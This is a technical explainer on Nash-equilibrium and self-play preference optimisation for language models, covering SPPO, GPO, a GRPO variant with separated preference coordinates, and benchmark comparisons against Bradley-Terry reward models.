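A preference model that allows cycles gives no fixed reward to maximise. Munos and co-authors at Google DeepMind proposed Nash learning from human feedback, which, as Liu and colleagues describe it, treats training as a game between two language models. Each generates a response, and each tries to make its own response the preferred one. Write $P(\pi \succ \pi')$ for the probability that people prefer a response from policy $\pi$ to one from policy $\pi'$. The aim is to find

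$$\max_\pi \min_{\pi'} P(\pi \succ \pi')$$

which is the policy that does best against its most effective opponent. Since a policy always ties with itself, the solution is a policy that no opponent beats more than half the time.

In the symmetric cycle where each preference is 2/3, this policy gives A, B and C a third of the time each. The solution is less obvious for an uneven cycle, such as one where 90% of people prefer A to B, 60% prefer B to C and 60% prefer C to A.

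| Response | Average win rate against the other two | Share in the equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| A | 65% | 1/6 |
| B | 35% | 1/6 |
| C | 50% | 2/3 |

In a three-way cycle, each response's share is proportional to the margin between the other two. C has the largest share because the margin between A and B is the widest. When all pairs are equally common, Bradley-Terry training ranks A first, and a policy trained with a weak penalty would nearly always answer A, although 60% of people prefer C to A. The equilibrium policy only ties with a policy that always answers A, but no other policy beats it on average.

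Liu and colleagues prove that, when no two responses tie, the equilibrium policy mixes responses exactly when no single response beats all the others, and that any mix contains at least three. They present this mixing as a way to preserve minority preferences. They also show that, for a fixed number of labelers, the chance that one response beats all the others shrinks to zero as the number of responses $n$ grows, roughly like $1/\sqrt{n}$ with three labelers. Like their theorem on cycles, this result concerns a few labelers, who may be a noisy sample of a population that does have a winner. When there is a winner, equilibrium training does nothing to preserve minority preferences. If 51% of people prefer one answer and 49% prefer the only alternative, the equilibrium policy always gives the first.

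Self-play is the usual way to approach the equilibrium. In self-play preference optimization (SPPO), the policy generates several responses to each prompt, five in the experiments of Huang and colleagues, and the preference model compares them with one another. Let $w_t(y)$ be the average probability that response $y$ wins against a response from the current policy $\pi_t$. The next policy is

$$\pi_{t+1}(y) \propto \pi_t(y)\, e^{\eta\, w_t(y)}$$

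where $\eta$ sets the size of the step. Responses that win more often than average become more common.

The procedure doesn't settle when preferences are cyclic. In the symmetric cycle, suppose the policy gives A half of the time and B and C a quarter each. The win rates are then 50% for A, 46% for B and 54% for C, so C becomes more common. Once C is common enough, B starts to win more, and then A does. The policy circles around the even mix, and each exact update takes it slightly farther out. The average of the policies from all the rounds does approach the equilibrium, with an error that shrinks like $1/\sqrt{T}$ after $T$ rounds. Zhang and colleagues and Huang and colleagues both prove guarantees for this average, but in their experiments they trained for three rounds and evaluated each round's policy separately. To use the average, a developer would have to keep every round's model and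 pick one at random for each response.

Zhang and colleagues also propose general preference optimization (GPO), which replaces the win rate in the update with the average log-odds. This changes the equilibrium, because log-odds give more weight to lopsided preferences. In the uneven cycle, C's share rises from 67% to 73%. When one response beats all the others, both versions lead to it.

### Results on AlpacaEval

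Zhang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with each method and tested the resulting models on AlpacaEval 2.0, where an AI judge compares a model's answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo. Such judges tend to favour longer answers, so the benchmark also includes a length-controlled win rate. These are the win rates after the third round, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge.

| Preference model and training | Plain, Bradley-Terry | Plain, general preference model | Length-controlled, Bradley-Terry | Length-controlled, general preference model |
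|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, SPPO | 42.1% | 45.6% | 40.0% | 36.1% |
| 2B, GPO | 44.2% | 48.3% | 42.2% | 37.7% |
| 8B, SPPO | 40.9% | 41.6% | 42.6% | 39.5% |
| 8B, GPO | 38.6% | 41.5% | 40.4% | 39.0% |

In every row, the general preference model has the higher plain win rate but the lower length-controlled rate. The policies trained with it wrote answers 17% to 65% longer on average. Zhang and colleagues suggest that it may recognise the value of thorough answers better. It may also simply have learned a stronger preference for length. When they adjusted the training for length, the two models were almost level after one round, at 45.55% and 45.51%.

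Huang and colleagues' later experiments include the hybrid and two more benchmarks, Arena-Hard (difficult prompts) and MT-Bench (conversations scored out of 10). Each cell shows two results after three rounds, as before, the first using a preference model based on Gemma-2B and the second using one based on Llama-3.1-8B.

| Training signal | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
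| None (starting model) | 33.1% | 29.9% | 8.07 |
| Bradley-Terry | 40.1% / 40.6% | 40.9% / 43.7% | 8.08 / 7.99 |
| General preference model | 40.3% / 41.1% | 42.1% / 41.2% | 7.70 / 7.55 |
| Hybrid | 43.0% / 40.6% | 43.6% / 44.6% | 8.11 / 8.21 |
| Hybrid with a schedule | 44.8% / 41.9% | 46.8% / 44.7% | 8.24 / 7.86 |

The general preference model now matches Bradley-Terry on AlpacaEval, but training with it makes the policy clearly worse than the starting model on MT-Bench. The hybrid does best overall. It beats Bradley-Terry on AlpacaEval by three points with the smaller preference model, but with the larger one it has no advantage unless Huang and colleagues also apply their schedule.

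In round $t$, that schedule multiplies the hybrid's score difference by $1 + 1/\sqrt{t}$ and its cyclic part by $1 - 1/\sqrt{t}$. The cyclic part has a weight of 0 in the first round, 0.29 in the second and 0.42 in the third, while the score's weight never drops below 1.58. So the method with most of the best results relies mainly on the score. Huang and colleagues also tried the reverse schedule, which starts with the cyclic part alone, and the length-controlled win rate fell from 41.9% to 38.7%. They interpret this as a reason to learn general quality before finer distinctions. The drop is also what we would expect if the cyclic part added little useful information.

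AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard are poor tests of equilibrium training because they compare every policy with one fixed opponent. Each response has a single win rate against that opponent, so the best policy picks the response with the highest win rate, and mixing responses can't improve on it. To find out whether equilibrium training makes policies harder to beat, researchers would have to compare the trained policies with one another and with new opponents trained to exploit them.

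### Keeping the coordinates separate

*General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (Umer, Mohsin and colleagues, May 2026) reported a much larger improvement from the general preference model. The paper starts from group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common reinforcement-learning method in which the policy generates a group of responses to each prompt and the reward model scores them. Each response's advantage is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes responses with positive advantages more likely.

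Their method keeps the general preference model's pairs of coordinates separate until the last step. With $m = 6$ there are three pairs. For each response in a group of eight, the method computes its average score against the other seven on each pair of coordinates. It standardises these averages within the group, separately for each pair, and adds the three results using the prompt-dependent weights. A monitor tracks the share of the variation between responses that comes from each pair. If these shares drift too far from their starting values, the method reduces the weight of the pair whose share has grown and strengthens the penalty for moving away from the starting model.

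The purpose is to stop the policy from exploiting one quality, such as length, at the expense of everything else. But standardising can also reverse the model's ranking of two responses. Suppose a group contains only responses A and B, and the weights are all 1. The three pairs of coordinates contribute 2, −0.1 and −0.1 to the log-odds that people prefer A to B. The total is 1.8, so the model predicts that 86% prefer A. After standardising, the contributions to A's advantage are 1, −1 and −1, so training makes B more likely. This is right if A's large lead comes from an exploit and wrong if A really is much better in one important respect, but standardising treats both cases the same way.

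Standardising also keeps updates large near an equilibrium. The responses there have nearly equal averages, so the standard deviation of those averages is tiny, and dividing by it turns small differences into advantages of the usual size.

After three epochs from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with 8B reward models, the results were as follows.

| | GRPO with Bradley-Terry | Method of Umer and colleagues |
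|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval, length-controlled | 41.92% | 56.51% |
| AlpacaEval, plain | 40.51% | 48.33% |
| Average length of answers | 1,893 | 1,600 |
| Arena-Hard v2 | 0.8% | 1.3% |
| MT-Bench | 7.69 | 8.33 |
| WildBench (requests from real users) | 35.41 | 37.98 |

This is the best evidence so far that a vector-valued preference model can improve a policy, since the gain comes with shorter answers and appears on all four benchmarks. The 14.6-point gap may somewhat overstate the benefit. The Bradley-Terry run did best before the third epoch and then declined, so part of the gap reflects how well each method withstands long training. Umer and colleagues used one starting model, one source of preference data and AI judges throughout. Their AlpacaEval figures for SPPO and GPO are the same as those of Zhang and colleagues, so those comparisons combine results from two studies.

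Ablations by Umer and colleagues suggest that cycles explain little of the gain. With a single pair of coordinates, the length-controlled win rate was 44.21%, only 2.3 points above the Bradley-Terry run. They treat this version as equivalent to an ordinary reward, but two coordinates are enough to express a three-way cycle. Adding the second and third pairs gave the other 12.3 points. Standardising all the pairs together instead of separately lowered the win rate by about 4 points, and turning off the monitor lowered it by 3.7. So most of the benefit seems to come from judging responses on several qualities and keeping any one from dominating. Several ordinary scores, one for each quality, might give the same benefit if standardised separately, but Umer and colleagues don't test this.

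### The case for keeping a single score

The extra computation is a good argument against pair-reading networks but a weak one against the other two designs, which need one pass per response, as a Bradley-Terry reward model does. The vector models also need other responses to compare against, because they don't assign a reward to a response on its own. A method that samples one response per prompt must therefore generate extra responses or store a fixed set. SPPO and GRPO already generate a group, so they need only a few more multiplications.

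A single score also gives training a fixed target. If the policy's average score rises, its responses have improved by the reward model's standard, which stays the same in the next round. With a comparison model, the target moves with the policy, so a win rate of 50% against the current policy may mean either that training has reached an equilibrium or that the policy is halfway around a cycle. The fall in MT-Bench scores under the general preference model is a practical reason for caution, although the Bradley-Terry run of Umer and colleagues also deteriorated. Progress towards a fixed target is easier to track, but the policy can still exploit the reward model's errors.

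The argument from auditing is stronger. To check a reward model on 1,000 responses, a developer can sort the 1,000 scores and read the responses at the top and bottom. With a comparison model, there are 499,500 pairs to check, and the vectors do little to reduce that work. Rotating every response's vector by the same angle within one pair of coordinates leaves all the predictions unchanged, so a coordinate has no meaning by itself. Umer and colleagues find that their three coordinate pairs correspond roughly to recognisable contrasts, such as helpfulness against verbosity, but an auditor would have to re-establish this for each newly trained model. The hybrid provides a score to sort, but that score doesn't fully determine the ranking.

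A developer can also keep the single score for training and use a comparison model only to find prompts where preferences may be cyclic. For each prompt, the comparison model's log-odds among several responses can be split into a score part and a cyclic part, which takes one extra pass per response. If the cyclic part is large, it is worth paying for repeated human comparisons to check whether the cycles are real, since they may be errors in the model's predictions.
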